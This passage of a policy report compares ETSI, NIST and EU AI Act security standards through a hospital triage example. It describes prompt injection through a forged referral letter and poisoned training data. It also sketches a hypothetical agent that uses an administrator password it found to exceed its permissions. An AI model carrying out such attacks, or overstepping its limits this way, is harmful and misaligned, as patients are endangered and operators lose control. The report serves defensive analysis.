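If the vendor later corrects a weakness in the original model, the hospital has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. As a Developer, it also has to train the people who do this work in secure coding and design for AI, and few hospitals are likely to have such people on staff.

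Holding both roles also weakens some of the safeguards. Several provisions require a Developer to inform a System Operator, for instance about threats it cannot resolve, but a hospital that is both can only inform itself. In practice, the team that fine-tunes the model has to tell the people who run the emergency department's software, but ETSI assigns duties to organisations and leaves them to decide how to divide those duties internally. The hospital could still repeat the failure seen with the forged referral letter, where each department did its own job and nobody followed the whole attack.

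Fine-tuning by the hospital also weakens testing. The standard requires a Developer to test before release and a System Operator to test before deployment. When a vendor develops the product and a hospital operates it, two organisations with different interests test it. After fine-tuning, the same hospital team could carry out both tests on the adapted model and miss the same weakness both times.

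### Five provisions at work

When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, Provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that it has only the permissions it needs to function and to assess the risks of granting them. An auditor could list everything the triage software's account may do and ask the hospital which function needs each permission. If the account can delete patient records and no function involves deletion, the hospital has not met the provision.

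However, the hospital decides what the functions are. If it wants the model to move urgent patients up the waiting list automatically, the provision lets the model have the permission it needs. David C recommends a stricter rule against prompt injection, under which the model would lose that permission while it was reading an outside doctor's letter. ETSI separately requires developers to manage the extra risk from unnecessary functions, for example when they use a model that can process images and sound in a product that needs only text.

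Under provision 5.1.3-2, a Developer that cannot resolve a threat has to tell System Operators, who have to tell End-users. For the triage system, the vendor would warn the hospital that hidden instructions in a letter may influence the model, and the hospital would warn its nurses. The warning is valuable because a nurse may be the last person who can notice that a rating does not fit the patient.

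The standard recommends, but does not require, that such a warning include a detailed description of the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. A single sentence in a staff newsletter might therefore be enough for conformity. The duty also covers only identified threats, so a vendor could reduce what it has to report by looking for fewer problems, although separate requirements to analyse threats and test products limit this.

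Provision 5.2.2-3 requires Developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate and give each user only the access they need. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account on the test server should not be able to reach the live triage system from there. Training data that does not come from public sources "shall only be present in the training and development environments".

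The hospital cannot comply with a literal reading of that last rule. Its training data consists of patient letters, and the originals have to stay in the patient records, where doctors need them and the live triage system retrieves them. ETSI presumably means only the copies made for training, but the distinction is missing from the text. The rule also does not fully contain the data, because if a model has memorised parts of the letters, they enter the live system in its weights.

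Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording the source of training data, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection, so that Developers can work out whether a reported poisoning attack is in their data. Suppose an attacker bought an abandoned medical website on 3 March and replaced its articles. A vendor that copied the site on 1 February would have the old articles, but one that copied it on 10 March would probably have the attacker's. Without the date, a vendor would know only that it had copied the site.

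ETSI states that the documentation "should include at a minimum" these details, which makes even the minimum optional. The same provision requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data and where it came from, so they could hardly omit the source altogether, but they could more easily omit the date. This requirement covers only public data. The hospital's own letters fall under a separate recommendation to document the sources of fine-tuning data.

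Under provision 5.2.3-3, Developers and System Operators have to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The hospital therefore cannot rely on the vendor's published results. Repeating the evaluations is a sensible protection against a tampered-with copy of the model, or against results that do not hold for the hospital's kind of text. But ETSI does not define which evaluations to repeat or what result is good enough. A hospital could re-run one accuracy test, get a poor score, and use the model anyway without violating this provision.

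Other provisions cover re-testing after a change. One requires a security assessment before a model is released to End-users, so it applies if the hospital fine-tunes the model every year and gives the new version to its nurses. Another recommends treating major updates like new models. It is more specific, since it calls for a new round of security testing, but it is not binding. The standard would be clearer if one provision covered every change that can alter the model's behaviour.

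### What an outsider could check

*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, by Hall, a civil servant in the department that wrote the British code, describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements". Some of them are. Developers and System Operators have to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw, and anyone can look for it. An auditor with access to the hospital's files can check whether it has an asset inventory and an incident plan, and whether it told nurses about a model update before installing it.

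Most of these checks show only that a document exists or that somebody sent a message, not that the work behind it was good. A hospital could copy its incident plan from a template and never consider what to do if the triage model began to underrate chest pain. ETSI does require organisations to test and maintain the plan, so an auditor could ask for records of those tests, which are better evidence than the plan itself.

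Other requirements depend on judgement. Developers and System Operators have to identify "appropriate measures" to secure models and data, and Developers have to apply "proportionate protections" to training data and weights that could be confidential. If the hospital kept its fine-tuned weights behind an ordinary staff password, one auditor might accept this because the model is small and has little commercial value, while another might reject it because the weights may contain traces of patient letters. The standard has no criterion for settling that disagreement.

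Provision 5.1.2-2 has the opposite problem, because its wording is absolute. It requires Developers and System Operators to design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to include prompt injection, and no known defence stops every prompt injection. Every system based on a language model therefore fails if "withstand" means resisting all such attacks. If it means resisting some of them, the standard would have to specify which attacks and how often. The standard warns elsewhere that a higher level of risk remains after controls, which suggests the weaker reading, but auditors would then have to decide the threshold themselves.

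The standard leaves much to interpretation, including how to handle prompt injection. ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs special attention, but none of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection. It is also not among the three attacks that ETSI recommends covering in a threat analysis, though these are only examples. A careful hospital would add prompt injection to its analysis, but an auditor could not point to a provision that requires it by name.

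The principle on disposal is also hard to apply literally. An organisation that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model has to dispose of it securely. This makes sense for a hospital that transfers its model and has no reason to keep a copy. But if the hospital shared ownership with a neighbouring hospital so that both could use the model, it would have to delete the model. An auditor would probably ignore the literal meaning here, but each exception like this makes the result depend more on the auditor. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity and could settle some of these questions.

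### Cost and independent testing

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, considering factors that include the cost of the controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Some allowance for cost is unavoidable, as no hospital can afford every possible control. But using the organisation's own risk tolerance is a problem because other people may suffer most of the harm.

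In a hypothetical example, a control costs a hospital €50,000 a year and would prevent an attack that has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The attack would cost the hospital €1 million in repairs and fines, and cause harm to patients that an economist might value at €4 million. The hospital's own expected loss is 0.02 × €1 million = €20,000 a year, so the control looks too expensive. If the hospital also counts the harm to patients, the expected loss is 0.02 × €5 million = €100,000 a year, and the control is worth twice its price. A public hospital would probably count that harm, but a company that runs triage software for many hospitals might not, and the provision doesn't require it to.

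EN 304 223 already requires a System Operator that uses a poorly documented model to be able to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that there was no other supplier. The same duty could apply to every serious risk that an operator leaves untreated because of cost. The operator would still make the decision, but an auditor could see whose losses it had considered.

Independent testing is also voluntary. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends that System Operators and Developers use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems. This was one of the provisions the British government kept when it cut its more detailed draft on testing. Respondents to the consultation also warned of a shortage of skilled people, which was a reason for caution. If every small company had to hire outside testers, many might buy a cheap and superficial test.

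For a hospital that builds and runs its own system, though, this is probably the most important recommendation in the standard. The people who chose the training letters and wrote the system prompt share assumptions about how an attacker would behave, and their tests are likely to reflect them. Making the recommendation mandatory only for high-risk uses, or for organisations that are both Developer and System Operator, would bring in outside testers without imposing the cost on everyone.

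### Agents

ETSI EN 304 223 never mentions AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account, often with little supervision. Its closest reference is to "autonomous systems", which appear in the definition of Affected Entities as examples of technologies that other AI systems might affect.

Several provisions still apply to agents. The limit on permissions matters more for an agent than for a model that only writes text. The requirement to log "system and user actions" would give investigators a record of what an agent did. The general duty to analyse threats also applies, because the standard covers every deployed AI system.

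The gaps become visible if the hospital extends its triage model into an agent that reads referral letters, looks up records, orders blood tests and emails outside doctors. Each permission is necessary for one of these functions, so the hospital could justify them all. But an attacker could exploit the combination by forging a letter with instructions for the agent to look up another patient's record and email it to the attacker. A thorough risk assessment would catch this, but ETSI does not tell assessors to examine permissions together. It also does not require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse. ETSI only recommends designing the system for human oversight, and it requires technical measures to support oversight only where the organisation has chosen oversight as a way to control risk.

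EN 304 223 has no provisions on agents that delegate tasks to other agents, or on what an agent may remember from one patient to the next. This is partly because its main ideas date from 2023 and 2024. It is still a serious weakness, since national bodies were adopting the standard in 2026, when companies were already using agents for much of their daily work. In the theft from Binance, the attackers exploited an internal AI tool to reach employees' computers, and a stricter rule on combined permissions would have been directly relevant.

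### The case for a flexible baseline

The British government left so much open because it wanted one text for both companies that train large models and small firms that adapt them, and because it did not want to tie the text to techniques that would soon be out of date. ETSI's examples of users range from a software company detecting fraud to a law firm researching cases. A fixed limit on requests per minute that suited the law firm would not work for a fraud detector that has to check every payment.

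Detailed rules also go out of date. If a standard had required filters for known malicious phrases in 2023, organisations would now have to maintain a defence that attackers can avoid by rewording their instructions. Changing a European standard requires another round of national consultation and voting. The government therefore moved much of the detail into an implementation guide, which became ETSI's TR 104 128 and is easier to revise because nobody has to conform to it.

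The consultation responses gave only moderate support for this approach. When the government asked whether the draft was detailed enough, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. The government called the 45% a majority, which is true only among those who answered yes or no. Even among those who answered yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail or guidance.

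There is also little evidence on cost. Of 65 organisations, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures. The government replied that a successful attack costs more than good security, but that comparison is incomplete without the probability of an attack and an estimate of how much the code would reduce it. A flexible text at least lets a small organisation address its largest risks first instead of spending its whole budget on a fixed list of requirements.

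Flexibility becomes a problem when people treat conformity as proof of security. In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, promises organisations "full confidence" in secure AI systems, but the standard itself includes a warning about the risk that remains. A hospital that hired outside testers, analysed its logs daily and rehearsed the failure of its triage system could conform, and so could one that did none of these things.

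A first standard in a fast-changing field can reasonably let organisations choose their own controls, but there is much less reason to leave open what they must record. The standard could require a date for each source of training data, a list of repeated evaluations with their results, and a reason for each serious risk accepted, without tying anyone to a particular technology. Large vendors probably keep most of these records already, and a hospital with one triage model would need only a few pages.

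## How NIST extends its existing security controls to AI

NIST is adapting two documents that many organisations already use, the Cybersecurity Framework and a catalogue of controls called SP 800-53, rather than writing new provisions for AI as ETSI did. The aim is to let security teams protect AI systems with the methods they apply to their other systems. NIST is writing a profile that adapts the framework to AI and a series of overlays that adapt the catalogue. It had finished neither by December 2026, but the drafts are detailed enough to judge the approach.

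### The framework and the catalogue

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is voluntary and has three levels. The top level has six functions: Govern (set policy and responsibilities), Identify (know the assets and risks), Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function is divided into categories, which contain just over a hundred subcategories in total. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as an organisation managing its users' credentials, but does not prescribe a method, such as passwords or smart cards.

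SP 800-53 is more concrete. Each control has a code, a name, a statement of what the organisation has to do, and a discussion that explains the control without adding requirements. For instance, AC-06 is Least Privilege, in the Access Control family. Many controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, for details such as how often to do something. Some have enhancements, which strengthen the base control and have a second number in brackets.

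No organisation could sensibly apply the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. US federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, and anyone else, in any country, may use it for free.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its profile by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. A profile usually selects and ranks a framework's outcomes for one field of use. This one goes through the framework's subcategories and considers each from three angles, called focus areas:

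- Secure is about protecting AI systems and their components.
- Defend is about using AI in an organisation's own defence, and the problems that this brings.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI.

Only Secure covers the same topics as ENISA's framework and EN 304 223. A hospital that uses no AI would still have reason to read the Thwart entries, because criminals can use AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

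NIST proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for every entry. Outcomes rated 1 are high priority, and an organisation should typically address them immediately if it has the resources. Outcomes rated 2 come next, and those rated 3, which NIST calls "foundational", are the least urgent.

The subcategory PR.AA-01 shows how the pieces fit together. PR stands for the Protect function and AA for its category on identity management, authentication and access control. The outcome is that the organisation manages identities and credentials for authorised users, services and hardware. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from May, reproduces the entries along with proposed additions on AI agents. Without those additions, they come to this:

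| Focus area | Priority | Entry | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need their own identities and credentials, so that the organisation can trace what they do | The triage software gets its own account instead of sharing the nurses' |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins that older rules miss; AI tools used for defence need traceable identities too | A monitoring tool notices a family doctor's account logging in at 3 a.m. from another country |
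| Thwart | 1 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply, because AI makes it easier for attackers to obtain credentials | The hospital keeps up its usual checks on passwords and accounts |

The Secure entry gives the hospital a specific task. If the triage software used a nurse's account, the hospital could not tell from the logs whether the nurse or the model had opened a patient's record. The Thwart entry has the same top priority but adds no new work for the hospital, since the ranking measures an outcome's importance, not how much AI changes it.

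The subcategory describes an outcome the hospital should achieve, and NIST refers readers to 14 controls in SP 800-53, among other sources, for possible ways to achieve it. The overlays are meant to adapt controls like these to AI.

### From a general control to an AI control

An overlay is a set of changes that adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from SP 800-53, modify them for particular risks, add guidance, set values the catalogue leaves open, and drop controls that do not suit the system.

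In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of its first AI overlay, for predictive AI. These are systems that estimate an outcome from past data, as opposed to writing text or taking actions. The outline has two examples, a model that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants' CVs. NIST's method has three steps:

1. Match the attacks in its own catalogue, the one by Vassilev and colleagues, to controls that could counter them.
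2. Work out which of those controls the organisation should already have, on the assumption that it has applied the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, goes through all three. The general control requires an organisation to scan its systems for security flaws, but leaves a blank for the frequency, such as "monthly", or for a process for scanning at random. The control is already in the moderate baseline, so the overlay does not need to add it. NIST fills the blank by calling for scans when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to its risks.

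If NIST used the same wording for language models, the hospital would have to scan the triage system after each yearly round of fine-tuning. Under a monthly scanning rule, a flaw introduced by a new software library could remain in the live system for weeks. Under the new wording, the organisation must still decide which changes are "significant" and how long the regular intervals should be.

NIST also extends the discussion of RA-05. It notes that ordinary scans may not cover some parts of a predictive AI system, such as machine-learning libraries that change often, and asks organisations to consider how to adapt their tools. It also links the control to poisoning attacks. A scan can find an outdated library through which an attacker could reach the model, but the outline gives no method for finding a backdoor in the weights.

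The other worked examples follow a similar pattern. NIST drafted 11 in all, of which five are already in the moderate baseline and six would be additions. NIST does not change the required text of any of them, and it fills in a parameter only for RA-05. Everything else it adds is discussion, which organisations can use as they see fit. Under AC-06, for example, organisations "consider" giving training pipelines and other automated services their own identities. An assessor who checked only the required text would find little specific to AI. The list is far from final, as NIST named 48 further candidates, including differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what outputs reveal about any one person) and automatic voltage controls.

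The moderate baseline is also a doubtful starting point for the hospital. The federal scheme rates a system as high impact if its failure could lead to deaths, which clearly includes a triage system. The hospital would need to start from the larger high baseline and check for itself which of the overlay's assumptions still held. NIST said it would revisit the assumption of a moderate baseline based on feedback.

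### The five use cases

NIST plans overlays for five use cases, in four volumes that follow an introduction on method:

| Volume | Use case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Estimating when a scanner will break down |
| B | Adapting and using generative AI | The triage model |
| C | Security controls for AI developers | The vendor's work on the original model |
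| D | Using a single AI agent | An agent that reads letters and orders blood tests |
| D | Using several AI agents together | One agent reads the letters and passes tasks to others |

The hospital would have to wait for volume B because its model produces text. Organisations can combine overlays. The hospital would also need volume D if it turned the model into an agent, and parts of volume C might be useful because it fine-tunes the model.

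### What the comments asked for

NIST held a workshop on both projects in January 2026 and three online working sessions on the profile in April and May. It received more than 1,400 comments on the profile. NIST reported that workshop participants supported the draft and wanted more on agents, testing and who is accountable for AI security. They wanted practical resources that small organisations could use, but asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed guidance would soon be out of date. The official summary, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), also lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes.

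Using both a profile and overlays is a reasonable way to address these conflicting wishes. The profile can stay general while the overlays provide the detail, and NIST can revise one overlay without reopening the rest. But until the overlays exist, organisations have only the general profile.

Commenters found the priorities unclear. They asked for different names, an extra level and an explanation of how NIST had arrived at the rankings. In the *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first working session, NIST set out four options and preferred the most drastic, dropping the priorities altogether. It argued that priorities differ between sectors such as healthcare and retail, could clash with those in other profiles an organisation uses, and would soon be outdated.

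These are fair objections to a single ranking for everyone, but without it a small hospital faced with over a hundred outcomes would lose its only suggestion of where to start. NIST could have kept some of that help by choosing one of the rejected options, which was to replace the priorities with a mark showing how much AI changes each outcome. That depends much less on the sector than urgency does. The mark would have shown the hospital that it has new work to do under the Secure entry for PR.AA-01 and no new work under the Thwart entry.

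The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" also drew criticism. Rasmussen, a security professional who commented on the draft, counted 151 uses of it in 428 entries, though some of those entries also give a reason, as the Thwart entry for PR.AA-01 does. Other critics objected that the phrase was ambiguous and could hide where AI changes the risk. They argued that standard controls do not fully cover prompt attacks on language models, theft of their weights or risks in their training data.

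NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is more candid because it reports that NIST looked for such considerations and found none. But NIST would define the phrase to mean that the existing security programme is "sufficient for AI systems", within acceptable risk. That does not follow, because NIST may have found nothing because nobody has yet studied the question. NIST did not choose a definition that would have reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to the AI system's components, connections and outputs.

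The second session dealt with agents and zero trust, an approach in which no user, device or program is trusted by default and the system checks each request in its context. The Binance thieves benefited from trust granted by default. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session, NIST proposed adding both topics to selected subcategories. It rejected a separate section on agents because readers would find it harder to apply alongside the rest, and it thought covering agents in every subcategory would give them too much weight.

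For the third session, NIST prepared another *Discussion Essay* (2026), mainly on roles, supply chains and a spreadsheet version of the profile. Some commenters considered an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that goes into an AI system, necessary for audits, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST preferred to include it, with a minimum set of fields such as the training data sources, fine-tuning datasets, system prompts, the documents a system retrieves, and a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the hospital recorded the hash when it approved the triage model, it could later check that nobody had swapped or altered the weights, but it could not use the hash to tell whether the approved model already had a backdoor.

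### Where the drafts stand

None of these proposals had appeared in a new draft by December 2026. NIST's project web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST has to release at least one more public draft before the final version.

The overlays are further behind. NIST first hoped to issue a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. In December, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, but that now looks optimistic.

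On 20 October, NIST renamed the overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS under the president's order on "Super Intelligence", but it did not change documents it had already issued. The Cyber SI Profile page therefore has a draft of the Cyber AI Profile. NIST is also using the new term in its broader guidance on the responsible use of AI. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which is to succeed the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0.

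### Agents as users and as a source of incidents

NIST's work on agents in 2026 goes beyond the two drafts. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on agent security, received over 500 responses, and plans to use them in the agent overlay. The centre also tests how easily attackers can hijack agents, and has worked with the security company Gray Swan on public competitions to attack agents.

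A separate NIST project deals with agents' identities. An agent often works with a person's credentials, so nobody can later prove whether the person or the agent took a given action. NIST wants to find out how existing standards for logins and permissions could be used to distinguish agents from people, limit what each agent may do, link each agent to the user it acts for, and record its actions.

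Linking the agent to a user would not stop an attack through a forged letter, because an agent with a nurse's permissions could open any record that the nurse may open, whoever wrote the instructions. To apply David C's rule on privileges, the system has to identify the source of each piece of text. The NIST project also covers tracking the origin of prompts and data, so that an organisation can use that information in decisions about an agent's actions. For prompt injection, this is probably the most valuable part of the project and the hardest to build, because a model mixes text from many sources before it acts.

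The agent measures NIST lists for the profile would also fill gaps in EN 304 223. Organisations would define when a person has to review an action, especially an irreversible one, and would require checks before an agent uses a tool in a sensitive way. They would also prepare response plans specifically for prompt injection and have a way to shut an agent down. So far, NIST lists these measures only as topics for discussion in a voluntary document.

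In October 2026, NIST went beyond attacks in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA). The document defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. The system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

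"Instructed" includes instructions from an attacker. If the hospital's agent emails a patient's record because it followed instructions in a forged letter, that is a cybersecurity incident. If the agent lacks permission to reorder the waiting list but does so to shorten the wait, using an administrator's password it found in a shared file, that is a control incident. The hospital might not know at first which kind of incident had occurred, so it would need the logs of everything the agent had read.

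The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The first practice covers technical controls, and eight of its ten measures carry codes from the Cybersecurity Framework. These include giving an agent no more access than its task needs and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway. One of the two measures without a code is to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of their task. This has no obvious equivalent in ordinary computer security, because conventional software does not interpret its instructions.

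NIST is also planning to revise its general guidance on incident response. In November it published a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### Can ordinary controls catch a model's mistakes?

NIST's case for reusing controls is largely practical. AI systems run on ordinary computers, and many organisations already have people who know how to choose, apply and assess SP 800-53 controls. Assessors can also use NIST's existing procedures for the overlays. NIST reports that the people it consulted strongly favoured building on what exists rather than inventing something new for AI. For a hospital security team with limited time, a second set of controls would take time away from the first.

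The evidence on real attacks partly supports this. Most of the failures in the Binance theft were conventional, even though the thieves used an AI tool. The guidance on control incidents also says organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and security flaws frequently. Patching a server or securing an exposed password therefore closes an opening that either criminals or the hospital's own agent could use.

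Extending a catalogue written for ordinary software can carry over assumptions that are false for AI. In the January outline, under SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified." This works for commands in a computer language, which have a fixed form, but not for instructions in plain English, and David C warns against the comparison. NIST was writing about predictive AI, and many predictive models cannot follow instructions. But one of its two examples is software that screens CVs. If a company builds such software on a language model, a sentence hidden in a CV could steer it without containing any command that a filter would recognise.

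The forged referral letter is harder to stop. NIST's candidate controls for the predictive overlay include SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and SI-15, which checks outputs against the expected content. If the overlay for generative AI included both, the letter would still pass the first check because it comes from a family doctor's account in the usual format. The model's answer, "low urgency", would pass the second because it is one of the expected ratings. Least privilege would stop the model from opening other patients' records, but the patient with chest pain could still wait even if every control worked as intended.

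The catalogue can still cover model behaviour. In the outline, NIST extends CM-04, on analysing the effects of changes, to how a model behaves, since a small configuration change can make its outputs biased or less accurate. Under SA-15(01), on quality metrics, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails the metrics they have set, a rule that EN 304 223 does not include.

Reusing existing controls therefore seems to work well for limiting what a model can reach, but less well for judging what it produces. SP 800-53 has controls for both. Limits on access mean much the same for a triage model as for a payroll program, but the right quality metrics depend on the task, and NIST leaves organisations to define them. The hospital would have to decide how many heart attacks the model may rate as non-urgent in testing, with and without forged letters, before it is too dangerous to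 use. Its emergency doctors should set that number, though its security team can run the tests.

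## How a security standard gains legal effect under the EU AI Act

NIST's profile and overlays are voluntary for a European hospital, and so is EN 304 223 unless a contract or a law requires it. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC is drafting prEN 18282 at the European Commission's request to support one paragraph of the AI Act. If the Commission accepts the finished text, a hospital that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

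### The duty in Article 15(5)

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I). Others are high-risk because of their use, such as emergency patient triage (Annex III).

Most of the duties fall on the provider. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. CEN-CENELEC's draft copies this definition. The hospital builds its triage system around a bought model and puts the system into service itself, so it is very probably the provider. It is also the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. If the hospital had bought a finished triage product and left it unchanged, the vendor would be the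 provider.

Article 15(5) of the Act sets security requirements for high-risk systems. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the technical solutions used to secure them must suit the circumstances and the risks. To address weaknesses specific to AI, providers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

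The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act does little to explain these attacks or indicate what might be appropriate. The hospital could not work out from Article 15(5) how many of its letters to check before fine-tuning, or what to do with a suspicious one. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards.

### From a request to a citation

A European standard becomes a harmonised standard in six steps:

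1. The Commission makes a request. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), cybersecurity is the eighth of ten subjects. The Commission wants the standards to include, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria".
2. A committee writes a draft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* dates the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, to June 2021. Its Working Group 5 wrote prEN 18282.
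3. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 12-week period in which countries vote and comment on the draft. Partner and liaison organisations, of which JTC 21 has 17, can comment too.
4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses the standard against its request and the legal requirements that the standard aims to cover.
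6. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2024) adds that national bodies then have to adopt the standard and remove any that conflict with it.

The legal effect comes from Article 40 of the Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. High-risk systems that conform to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. An authority investigating the hospital would start by assuming that it had met those requirements and would need evidence to conclude otherwise, but the presumption does not make the system secure.

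EN 18286 has already been through the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard published in support of the Act. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure it follows the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard supports Article 17, so a hospital that followed it would gain no presumption of conformity regarding poisoned letters.

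Its timetable gives a rough idea of what to expect for prEN 18282:

| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry ends | 22 January 2026 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Standard adopted or published | 12 July 2026 | 12 January 2027 (forecast) |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Mid-April 2027, if this step takes equally long |

The January date is a forecast CEN-CENELEC had on record when the enquiry began. It is consistent with EN 18286, which took almost six months to go from the end of the enquiry to adoption. The April date depends on the Commission finding no serious problems with the text.

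### Ways to comply without the standard

Harmonised standards remain voluntary even after citation. A provider may use its own solutions if its technical documentation describes how they meet the Act's requirements. The hospital could draw on EN 304 223, NIST's controls or the cybersecurity guide from AESIA (Spain's AI supervisor), which matches its sections to parts of the Act. Without a presumption of conformity, the hospital would then have to persuade an authority that the result was sufficient.

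The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards are late or inadequate. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

Another route is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Under its Article 12, a product covered by both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that law requires, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 demands. A manufacturer that had ignored data poisoning could hardly meet the third condition, so this route is not a shortcut.

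This route would suit a company that sells AI software for screening job applicants better than it suits the hospital. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market, so it would not cover a system the hospital builds only for itself. It also exempts medical devices, which have their own legislation. Its standards are still at an early stage, with the first dated 18 November in the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

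The remaining route to legal effect is EU cybersecurity certification. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The presumption applies only if the Official Journal cites the scheme, and it extends only to the requirements that the certificate covers. The EU's first scheme builds on the Common Criteria, so a certificate for the triage server would give little assurance about the letters used to build the model.

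### The steps in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC organises the draft's requirements as a sequence of tasks for the provider, one clause for each. At the hospital, they could work out as follows:

| Clause | Task | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the circumstances | Record what the system is for, which assets it has, and how it runs on a crowded night |
| 7 | Identify vulnerabilities | Outside doctors write some of the training letters |
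| 8 | Identify threats | Someone with a stolen portal password adds doctored letters |
| 9 | Determine the risks | Estimate how likely this is and how badly patients could suffer, then decide whether to accept the risk |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | Check the letters' origin and have a plan for withdrawing the model |
| 11 | Test | Try doctored letters on a copy of the system, and repeat this after each round of fine-tuning |
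| 12 | Document | Keep a record of all these steps and write instructions for use |

Clause 5 sets out how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate, and the clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a subclause on linking them to the rest. A reader of the hospital's file should be able to start from the stolen password, find the weakness it exploits and see what the hospital did about it. EN 304 223 has separate provisions on threat analysis and controls, but the document as a whole is not organized around these links.

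The draft has no normative references, which are outside documents that a user must follow to conform, but in practice it relies on other standards. CEN-CENELEC expects providers to feed the results into the risk management system that the AI Act already requires, and did not design a separate one.

That connection matters because the draft defines risk in two ways. The general definition, from the AI Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition of *cybersecurity* risk, from the Cyber Resilience Act, refers to "loss or disruption", and CEN-CENELEC adds a note about harm to an organisation. A provider that used only the second definition could count the losses from a system failure and overlook the harm to a patient who waited too long. This would repeat the problem with the cost provision in EN 304 223. The committee probably didn't intend this narrow reading, since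 the draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A sentence in the clause on risk would settle the matter more clearly than the introduction does.

### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

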